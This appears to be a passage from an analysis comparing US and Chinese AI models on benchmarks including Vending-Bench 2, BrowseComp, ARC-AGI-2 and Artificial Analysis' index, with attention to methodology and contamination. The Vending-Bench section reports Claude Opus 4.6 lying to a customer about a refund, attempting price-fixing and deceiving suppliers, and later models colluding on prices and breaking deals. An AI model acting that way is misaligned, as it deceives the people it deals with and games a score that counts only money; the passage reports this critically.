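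Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the single judge with a changing panel of models, raised the limit to 250 turns and set the score for human work at 1,000. Scores from before and after these changes are not comparable. The current version uses another scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 1,809. The gap between the best US and Chinese models is now smaller than the margin of error, but in February it was not if Opus 4.6 is counted.

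### Vending-Bench 2: a simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench 2, written by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by message, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year.

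None of the steps is hard, but there are many. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of Andon Labs' own description, reports 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run. The harness trims the history the model can see to about 69,000 tokens, so the model has to keep notes and reminders about orders and prices.

According to Zhipu's report, Andon Labs ran the test of GLM-5, so this is one of the few launch scores that the developer did not measure. Each published balance is an average of five runs.

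| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 |
| GLM-5.1 (April) | $5,634 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| GLM-4.7 | $2,377 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1,198 |

GLM-5 earned 11 percent less than Opus 4.5, 19 percent less than Gemini 3 Pro and 23 percent more than GPT-5.2. The three US models ranked very differently on GDPval-AA, where GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro a distant last. A model can thus match "the US frontier" at one kind of work by beating a US model that is weak at it. GLM-5 was in the middle of the group on both tests. Kimi K2.5 finished with about a quarter of GLM-5's money and half as much as Zhipu's older GLM-4.7.

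Five runs are a small sample for a test in which one mistake can ruin a simulated year. According to the agent-software company Steel.dev, every model tested on the first version of Vending-Bench had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered. These failures did not become more common as the model's context filled up. Zhipu's table lists only averages, which could hide such failures. If one of GLM-5's five runs had ended with a balance of $0, the other four would have averaged $5,540, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's average. The order of GLM-5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore uncertain. Kimi K2.5's low average could come from several failed runs or from consistently poor trading.

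All the models were bad at this job by human standards. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GLM-5 made 7 percent of that and Opus 4.6 made 13 percent.

Opus 4.6 also earned some of its money dishonestly. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, citing Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not, tried to fix prices with competitors and deceived suppliers about its purchase history. The benchmark counts only the final balance, so such conduct can raise a score. It is unclear how much of Opus 4.6's $3,600 lead over GLM-5 came from this conduct, but the lead may overstate the model's advantage for a business that wants an honest agent.

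Andon Labs later tested newer US and Chinese models against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which is not comparable with the balances in the table because the models in this test had rivals in the market.

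### BrowseComp and context management

BrowseComp, another OpenAI test, has questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Chinese models have their largest lead on this test, and how the agent is run changes the score by 20 points.

Zhipu's search agent has tools to search, open a page, find text on a page and run Python code. The harness adds each result to the record that the model reads before its next step, and after dozens of pages this record becomes very long. Zhipu found that accuracy fell substantially once the record passed about 100,000 tokens. Context management means trimming or resetting the record so that the agent can keep working.

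GLM-5 answered 55.3 percent of the questions correctly with the whole record kept. Zhipu then applied a rule it calls keep-recent, which keeps the question, all of the model's own reasoning and actions, and only the five most recent tool results. The harness replaces each older result with a short note that the text has been left out. The rule raised the score to 62.0 percent.

The third method adds a full reset. If the record grows beyond 32,000 tokens even with keep-recent, the harness deletes the entire history of tool calls and the agent starts again with a fresh context. GLM-5 scored 75.9 percent with this method. The agent does better after a reset because it has room for many more steps and no longer has to read through its failed searches. Part of the 75.9 percent therefore comes from letting the agent search for longer, which also takes more computation.

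The table shows the scores in *GLM-5*, in percent. BrowseComp-ZH is a similar test that mainly covers the Chinese web.

| Model | BrowseComp | With context management | Gain | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.0 | 75.9 | 13.9 | 72.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 14.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | – | 65.8 | – | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 | 21.4 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 | 20.8 | 62.4 |

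Zhipu presents the 62.0 percent in the first column as GLM-5's score without context management, but according to an appendix, the agent kept only the last five turns in detail. With nothing removed, GLM-5 scored 55.3 percent, more than five points below Kimi K2.5's 60.6.

The second column has a similar problem. In its discussion of the results, Zhipu wrote that it had used a plain reset called discard-all, the same method as for Kimi K2.5. But in its description of the search agent, it credited the 75.9 percent to combining keep-recent with resets, and reported that this combination beat discard-all alone at every computing budget. If the second account is right, GLM-5 scored one point higher than Kimi K2.5 while using a better method than the simple reset used for Kimi K2.5.

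Other people may also find the score hard to reproduce. In *"Hierarchical Context Management" Reproducibility?*, a user asked what discard-all deletes. The agent might keep only the question, or it might keep its past reasoning, with or without the list of actions it had taken. These agents would behave differently, because one that keeps its past reasoning can avoid repeating a failed search.

Context management alone cannot explain GLM-5's lead over Opus 4.5. GLM-5 was 18.3 points ahead when neither model used context management and 18.1 points ahead when both did. Comparing one model's score with context management to the other's score without it is badly misleading. GLM-5's score with it is 39 points above Opus 4.5's score without it, but more than half of that gap comes from context management. Opus 4.5 with context management also beats GLM-5 without it, by 57.8 to 55.3.

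The rest of the set-up probably matters too. Zhipu chose the 32,000-token threshold by testing different values with its own agent, and it did not describe the tools, search engine or limits behind the US models' scores. *Lost in the Maze*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, introduced a search framework called SLIM, which has separate tools for searching and reading and periodically summarises the agent's record. With OpenAI's older o3 model, *Lost in the Maze* reports 56 percent on BrowseComp, eight points more than any other open-source framework with the same model. With Zhipu's small GLM-4.7 Flash, the gain over the next best framework was ten points. GLM-5's lead over GPT-5.2 is also ten points, so a difference in frameworks could account for all of it. The 18-point lead over Opus 4.5 is harder to explain this way, but a gap that large is possible, since ByteDance's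 own run of Opus 4.5 on DeepSearchQA scored more than 18 points below the official result.

Giving every model the same method would not make the comparison entirely fair either. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* tested hiding old results, which is essentially what keep-recent does, on models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. The gain was largest for models whose accuracy without it was in the middle of the range. A fixed rule therefore helps some models more than others, and a fairer test might let each developer choose its own method within the same budget.

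Some of the Chinese lead probably reflects real skill, because Zhipu trained GLM-5 for this kind of question. It collected more than two million web pages, linked the people, places and things they mention, and wrote questions that an agent could answer only by following several links. It discarded any question that a model without tools answered at least once in eight attempts, and any that an early search agent solved in a few steps. An agent trained on thousands of these questions should be good at BrowseComp, but it may not be as good at the simpler or vaguer searches that most people need.

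The BrowseComp-ZH results are another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 beats GLM-5 by 3.4 points and Kimi K2.5 by nearly 14, although one might expect the Chinese models to do better on the Chinese web than on the English one. Kimi K2.5 beats Opus 4.5 by 17 points or more on the original BrowseComp but only ties with it on BrowseComp-ZH.

### Customer service and tool use

Zhipu also reported scores on three tests of agents that work through other software. They are in percent.

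| Test | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 89.7 | 80.2 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| MCP-Atlas | 67.8 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 39.2 | 27.8 | 43.5 | 46.3 | 36.4 |

In τ²-bench, the agent acts as a customer service worker for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a second language model plays the customer. Both can take actions, so the agent may, for example, have to talk the customer through changing a setting on a phone instead of changing it itself.

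Zhipu changed the simulated customer's instructions in τ²-bench's shop and telephone company tests because the customer sometimes ended the conversation too early. The new shop customer must check that the agent has missed nothing before leaving, and must repeat the original request instead of picking one of the options the agent offers. This is a sensible fix, but it also makes the customer more helpful to the agent. MCP-Atlas is the only test for which Zhipu mentioned rerunning all the models, so the rivals' τ²-bench scores may come from conversations with the original customer. That makes GLM-5's four-point lead over GPT-5.2 weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

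Artificial Analysis ran the telephone part independently and measured 98 percent for GLM-5 and 98.2 for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The test can confirm that GLM-5 handles such calls well, but with scores this high it can't show whether another model is better. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced it in its index with a harder test about banking.

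MCP-Atlas is the fairest of Zhipu's own comparisons. It tests multi-step tasks with real tools, which the model reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Zhipu ran every model itself on the same 500 public tasks, with a ten-minute limit for each, and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the results. GLM-5 and the three US models all scored between 65.2 and 68.0 percent. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so these four are effectively tied. Kimi K2.5 scored 4.2 points below GPT-5.2, which suggests a real difference but could still be chance.

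The models are further apart on Tool-Decathlon, which also tests the use of real tools but has longer tasks. GLM-5 was seven points behind GPT-5.2 and four behind Opus 4.5, though slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.5 solved well under two thirds as many tasks as either GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5. GLM-5 also did worse relative to Opus 4.5 on the longer jobs in Zhipu's own programming test.

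## Reasoning tests with withheld questions

Some testers keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored about 5 percent on one such test, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-5.2 scored 53 percent. That is the widest gap, in percentage points, on any outside test of these models. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as their US rivals on contest mathematics, where the problems are public.

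### How ARC-AGI-2 works

Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. A language model receives the grids as rows of numbers, which stand for the colours that people see.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example puzzle with coloured rectangles and other shapes, all containing holes. The solver must give each of the other shapes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Other puzzles combine several rules, or make the choice of rule depend on a detail such as the colour of an outline.

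The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, tried out candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. It paid them for the session plus $5 for each correct solution. Each puzzle that the foundation kept for evaluating models was solved by at least two people. Overall, people solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, but the foundation counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so this figure includes people who looked briefly and moved on. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60 percent.

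The three evaluation sets have 120 puzzles each, and the foundation used the human results to match them for difficulty. Anyone can see the public set. The private set is for contests in which programs run without an internet connection. Commercial models usually run on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the questions there. The foundation uses a semi-private set for this, which it keeps from the public. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that this exposure to developers carries some risk of leakage.

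### The results of March 2026

The foundation published semi-private results for four Chinese models on 2 March 2026. Blockchain.News' *ARC-AGI-2 Results* (2026) lists these results with the cost per puzzle. The US scores in the table come from DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, *ARC-AGI-2* from the benchmark tracker AI Stats, and the 2026 report by Chollet and colleagues. The last column divides the cost per puzzle by the share of puzzles solved.

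| Model | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 52.9 | $1.90 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | $0.28 | $2.30 |
| GLM-5 | 5 | $0.27 | $5.40 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5 | $0.17 | $3.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | $0.12 | $3.00 |

GPT-5.2 solved about 63 of the 120 puzzles, Kimi K2.5 about 14, and GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 about six each. The 48-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 is too large to be chance. The standard error is about 4.6 points for GPT-5.2's score and 2 for GLM-5's, so the gap is more than nine standard errors. Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, had already scored 16.2 percent, more than any of the four Chinese models.

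The order of the bottom three means little. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5 percent as meaningful, because a model can solve a few puzzles by luck or with a crude shortcut. Kimi K2.5 scored clearly above that level.

The Chinese models' low prices saved little money here. Kimi K2.5 cost about a seventh as much as GPT-5.2 per puzzle attempted, but only a third less per puzzle solved. GLM-5 cost more per puzzle solved than either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

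The March results did not include Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance itself reported a score of 37.5 percent for the model, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. If an official run had confirmed that score, one Chinese model would have been ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in February.

### A smaller gap on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version, has the same format but simpler puzzles. Kimi K2.5 reportedly scored 65.3 percent and MiniMax M2.5 63.7 percent, close to the 65.7 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored at high effort. The newer US models did better, with Opus 4.5 scoring 80 percent at $1.47 per puzzle and GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, scoring 90.5 percent at $11.65.

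MiniMax M2.5 thus solved nearly two thirds of the older puzzles and almost none of the newer ones. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have a single rule, such as "objects fall down", and a program can find some of these rules by trying huge numbers of combinations. In a 2020 contest, before today's language models, the best single entry solved 20 percent of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly with this kind of search. The foundation removed puzzles vulnerable to such search when it built ARC-AGI-2. A score in the sixties on the old test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles rules that interact.

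### Why the Chinese models scored so low

Blockchain.News took the results to mean that Chinese open-weight models are strong mainly at narrow tasks. On this view, the puzzles show a weakness in general reasoning that familiar kinds of test don't show. The results could also mean that the US companies had trained their models more on such puzzles, or that the Chinese models did less thinking before they answered.

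A low score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of poor general reasoning, because small specialised programs have scored as high as these models. The winning entry in the foundation's 2025 contest used a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and scored 24 percent on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. That is twice Kimi K2.5's score for less money. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 8 percent. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, scored 4 percent, the same as DeepSeek V3.2. None of these programs can write an essay or repair software, so preparation for the format can evidently matter more than general ability.

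*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, describes how a company could prepare a language model for the secret questions without seeing them. The model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The company then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, possibly with millions of puzzles. By then the model has practised on so many similar puzzles that few of the secret questions are really new to it. The foundation believes this happened with leading reasoning models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

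Its main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends more time on reasoning. The foundation's instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours that the numbers stood for, yet the model's output correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The model must have learned this code from ARC data in its training. Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much that training helped. They also note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC-AGI results in their model documentation in 2025, so these companies had a reason to care about the score.

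US scores also rose fast. No model in the 2025 paper's May table scored above 3 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 percent in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent a month later. Some of that jump may come from running GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort and GPT-5.1 only at high. But a threefold rise in one month is easier to explain by OpenAI also training GPT-5.2 on similar puzzles than by such a large improvement in its general reasoning.

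The amount of thinking clearly matters within a single model. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results for Moonshot's next flagship at three effort settings:

| Kimi K3 setting | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65.7 | 12.4 |
| High | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Max | 94.5 | 60.4 |

At low effort, Kimi K3 scored almost the same as Kimi K2.5 on both tests. This does not prove that K2.5 just needed more time to think.

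The costs suggest that shorter reasoning doesn't explain why Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored far below Gemini 3 Pro. The puzzles are short, so nearly all of the expense should be for text that the model generates. Dividing each model's cost per puzzle by its output price gives a rough estimate of that text: 93,000 tokens for Kimi K2.5, 84,000 for GLM-5, 68,000 for Gemini 3 Pro and 136,000 for GPT-5.2. MiniMax M2.5 comes to 142,000 at the price of its slower version, or half that at the price of the faster one. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 therefore seem to have generated more text than Gemini 3 Pro. They seem to have generated less than GPT-5.2, so shorter reasoning might explain part of their gap to that model.

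According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the foundation marks a puzzle as wrong if the model doesn't produce a full answer. A model that reaches its output limit while still thinking therefore gets no credit, however close it was. This may have happened to the Chinese models on some puzzles.

A good harness can also raise scores. The company Poetiq built one in which the model writes a program for each puzzle, runs it and corrects its mistakes. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

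### What later Chinese models scored

Chinese scores then rose nearly as fast as the US ones had. Kimi K3 reached 60.4 percent in July 2026, less than six months after Kimi K2.5's release. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash at 65.8 percent in August and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1 percent in October. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4 percent, about eight times GLM-5's score, with less than a twentieth of its parameters.

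The February models' weakness was therefore not hard to fix. This fits the view that they lacked practice with such puzzles, though their successors probably also reason better in general. At max effort, Kimi K3 solved only slightly more than half of the public puzzles, a little below its score on the semi-private set, so it did not get that score by memorising the public ones. Training on newly generated puzzles would not have favoured the public set, so this comparison can't rule it out.

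ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the controls and the aim. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, but a wide gap between US and Chinese models has since opened again. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99 percent, while the highest score among the Chinese models the foundation had tested was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 5.8 percent. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash have no published result. The US companies may again have been quicker to train for a new test, or their models may be better at handling unfamiliar situations. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

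### FrontierMath and CritPt

Tests of research-level mathematics and physics offer a check on the ARC results, because developers cannot prepare a model for these subjects by training it on a few kinds of artificial puzzle. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Many would take a specialist hours or days. Models may use Python, and they get credit only for a correct final answer. Only 12 problems are public, according to Our World in Data.

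OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, or 31 percent. The model solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had, so there is no sign that the company's access helped. The Decoder gives 19 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 percent for the standard GPT-5.2 at xhigh reasoning effort, a difference of one problem.

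Chinese models did worse on the first three tiers. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, a short account of Epoch AI's data, puts the best Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind. It reports that Kimi and Qwen versions scored well below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and that the gap is clearer on harder problems. The account treats the open-weight models as a group, so it is evidence of a gap but does not measure it for any individual February release.

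CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis runs them without a harness and sends the answers to a grading server maintained by the benchmark's authors, according to its *CritPt Benchmark*. A comparison table for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the website AlphaNeural lists CritPt and 2026 AIME scores, in percent, for models slightly later than those of February.

| Model | CritPt | AIME 2026 |
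|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.1 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9 | 95.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.4 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.9 | 94.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.6 | 95.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3.7 | – |

The best comparison for February is between GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro eight days after GLM-5, and Zhipu released GLM-5.1, an improved version of GLM-5, in April. GLM-5.1 still trailed by 13 points, about two and a half standard errors, and the older GLM-5 would probably not have done better. MiniMax M3, a successor to M2.5, scored even lower. These results suggest that the February models were weaker at hard scientific reasoning, and that practice alone does not explain their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

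Zhipu closed this gap quickly as well. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 16 points higher than GLM-5.1, which brought Zhipu level with Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). CritPt can still separate strong models, because the highest score in November 2026 was 35.7 percent, by Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why contest mathematics cannot show the gap

The seven models that range from 4.6 to 27.1 percent on CritPt all score between 94.6 and 99.2 percent in the AIME column. The February models were just as close together. Zhipu reported 92.7 percent on the 2026 AIME for GLM-5, 93.3 for Opus 4.5 and 90.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The contest has 30 problems, so GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 differ by about a fifth of a problem, and all three models are within one problem of each other.

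Scores were similar on the 2025 HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Wizwand's *Reasoning on HMMT Feb. 2025* lists GPT-5.2 at 99.4 percent, GLM-5 at 97.9, Gemini 3 Pro at 97.3, Kimi K2.5 at 95.4 and Opus 4.5 at 92.9. Taken at face value, these results would make Opus 4.5 the weakest of the five at mathematics.

When two models solve nearly every problem, the stronger one has almost no way to show its advantage. Odds make this clearer. A model that solves 93 percent of a set has odds of about 13 to 1 on a typical problem. Suppose another model is so much better that its odds are three times as high, about 40 to 1. It would score

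40 / (40 + 1) ≈ 97.6 percent,

which on 30 problems is a lead of fewer than one and a half. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. On harder problems, where the weaker model has odds of 1 to 3 and solves 25 percent, the same threefold advantage gives the stronger model even odds and a score of 50 percent. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but the gap is about 5 points on the easy test and 25 on the hard one.

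Comparing odds also helps with the two ARC tests, since the simpler puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 compress differences somewhat. Opus 4.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about twice those of Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-1 and four and a half times those of Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, so the newer test's extra difficulty does not explain all of the increase in the gap. Kimi K2.5 had particular trouble with the new kinds of puzzle.

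Models may also have trained on contest problems, which appear online soon after the contest. On the February 2026 edition of HMMT, GLM-5.1 scored 82.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3 percent, both at least ten points below their predecessors' scores on the 2025 edition. The newer contest may just have been harder.

The leading US models have since come close to the maximum score on two of the withheld tests as well. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 in September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. ARC-AGI-2 is no longer useful for ranking the best US models, but it still shows how far behind them a weaker model is.

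## A composite index and users' blind votes

GLM-5 was far behind GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 but ahead of it at web search, so an overall ranking depends on which tests it includes and how it weights them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten tests in its Intelligence Index. In February 2026 GLM-5 scored 50, between GPT-5.2 at 51 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 49. On the Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, GLM-5 was the highest-ranked open-weight model but placed 11th overall for text and sixth for code.

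### How the index combines ten tests

Version 4.0 of the index was in use from January to June 2026. Artificial Analysis sorted the tests into four equally weighted categories.

| Category (25 percent each) | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office documents), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (44 command-line tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt |
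| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), IFBench (following instructions) |

Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself and gives every model the same instructions, which avoids many of the problems with developers' own tables. It repeated the tests more than ten times on some models and, according to VentureBeat, estimated a margin of error of less than one point at 95 percent confidence. That margin covers only random variation between runs. Another reasonable choice of tests or weights could change a model's score by much more.

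Most of the questions were also public. Private test sets made up only about a fifth of the weight in the version that replaced 4.0 in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled that share in September to make the index harder to game. Version 4.0 probably had a similar private share, because it already included the two main private parts, AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. The index therefore protects less against contamination than ARC-AGI-2 does.

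### The February ranking

These scores come from Artificial Analysis' articles on the individual models and from two DeepLearning.AI summaries, *GLM-5 Scales Up* and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 |
| GLM-5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
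| Kimi K2.5 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42 |

Zhipu had called GLM-5 comparable on average to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and better than Gemini 3 Pro. The index, for which an outsider chose and ran the tests, supports that claim almost exactly. Kimi K2.5 was one point behind Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax M2.5 nearly tied Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but was seven points behind it on the index, level with Zhipu's older GLM-4.7.

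One-point gaps mean little. GPT-5.2 scored 50 when version 4.0 came out, according to The Decoder, and 51 soon afterwards, probably because Artificial Analysis updated the GDPval-AA ratings it feeds into the index.

Artificial Analysis apparently published no index score for ByteDance's flagship, Seed2.0 Pro. It did test the smaller, cheaper Seed2.0 Lite, though that result is weak evidence of how Pro would score. LLMBase's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct vs Doubao Seed 2.0 lite (Reasoning)*, which copies Artificial Analysis's data, lists Lite at 36.3.

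Models with similar totals can have different strengths. GLM-5 was three points behind Opus 4.6 overall, but it scored 27.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam (from LMSpeed) against 36.7 for Opus 4.6 (from Design for Online's *Anthropic*), and it was nearly six points behind on SciCode. On office documents, the judge would prefer Opus 4.6's work about three times in four. GLM-5 partly offset these gaps on τ²-Bench Telecom, where it scored 98 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 92.1. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 came first on only three of the ten tests.

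The US models differ as much from one another. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.5 by two index points but solved two and a half times as many CritPt problems. A model can therefore be within three points of the frontier on an average score and still be far behind at what a particular user needs.

### AA-Omniscience: knowing more or guessing less

GLM-5 improved most over GLM-4.7 on AA-Omniscience, where its score rose from −36 to −1. Most or all of that gain came from declining to answer more often.

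The test has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The model has no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A second model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt.

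A correct answer earns one point and an incorrect one costs a point. Partially correct answers and refusals count as zero. If c is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly and i the percentage it answers incorrectly, then

score = c − i

hallucination rate = i / (100 − c).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 40 percent of the whole test.

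| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 88 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 58 | 10 |
| GLM-5 | at most 30 | at most 44 | −1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | −11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30 | 88 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7 | – | – | −36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 | 88 | −41 |

The limits for GLM-5 follow from two facts in Artificial Analysis' article *GLM-5*: the scores of the two Zhipu models, and a fall of 56 percentage points in the hallucination rate. GLM-4.7's rate cannot have been above 100 percent, so GLM-5's was at most 44. With the rate h written as a fraction, the definitions above give

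c = (score + 100h) / (1 + h).

At those upper limits, GLM-4.7 answered 32 percent of the questions correctly and GLM-5 answered 30 percent. If GLM-4.7's rate was 90 percent instead, the figures would be 28 and 25. Lower rates make the drop larger, so GLM-5's accuracy did not rise and probably fell by a few points. These figures show no sign that GLM-5 knows more than GLM-4.7, although it has twice as many parameters. It may not know less, though, because a model that guesses less also gets fewer answers right by luck.

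MiniMax's models at first changed in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis found that M2.5 answered 25 percent of the questions correctly, up from 22 percent for M2.1, but its score fell from −30 to −41 because its hallucination rate rose from 67 to 88 percent. M3, released by June, attempted only 30.9 percent of the questions and answered 15 percent of the full set correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its hallucination rate was 16.1 percent, so its score works out at about +1, even though it answered fewer questions correctly than M2.5.

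Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 0 by refusing every question, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. GLM-5 scored −1, one point lower, but VentureBeat reported that this score led the whole industry in "knowledge reliability". GLM-5 did have the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, but Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 had clearly higher scores.

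This matters for the overall ranking because the Intelligence Index counts accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately, at 6.25 percent each. The 56-point fall in GLM-5's hallucination rate was worth

0.0625 × 56 = 3.5 index points,

nearly half of its eight-point lead over GLM-4.7. If GLM-5 had guessed as freely as GLM-4.7, it would have scored about 46 or 47, roughly level with Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Pro earned only 4.1 index points from AA-Omniscience, while GLM-5 earned at least 5.3. More than a point of GLM-5's two-point overall lead over Gemini therefore comes from a test on which Gemini answered nearly twice as many questions correctly.

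Guessing less is still an improvement, because someone who asks about a drug dose or a point of law is better off with "I don't know" than with a confident error. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and few hallucinations may work well with search tools, since they can look up what they don't know. That would suit GLM-5, which did well at web search, but people who use it without search will get fewer answers.

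### The cost of a full run

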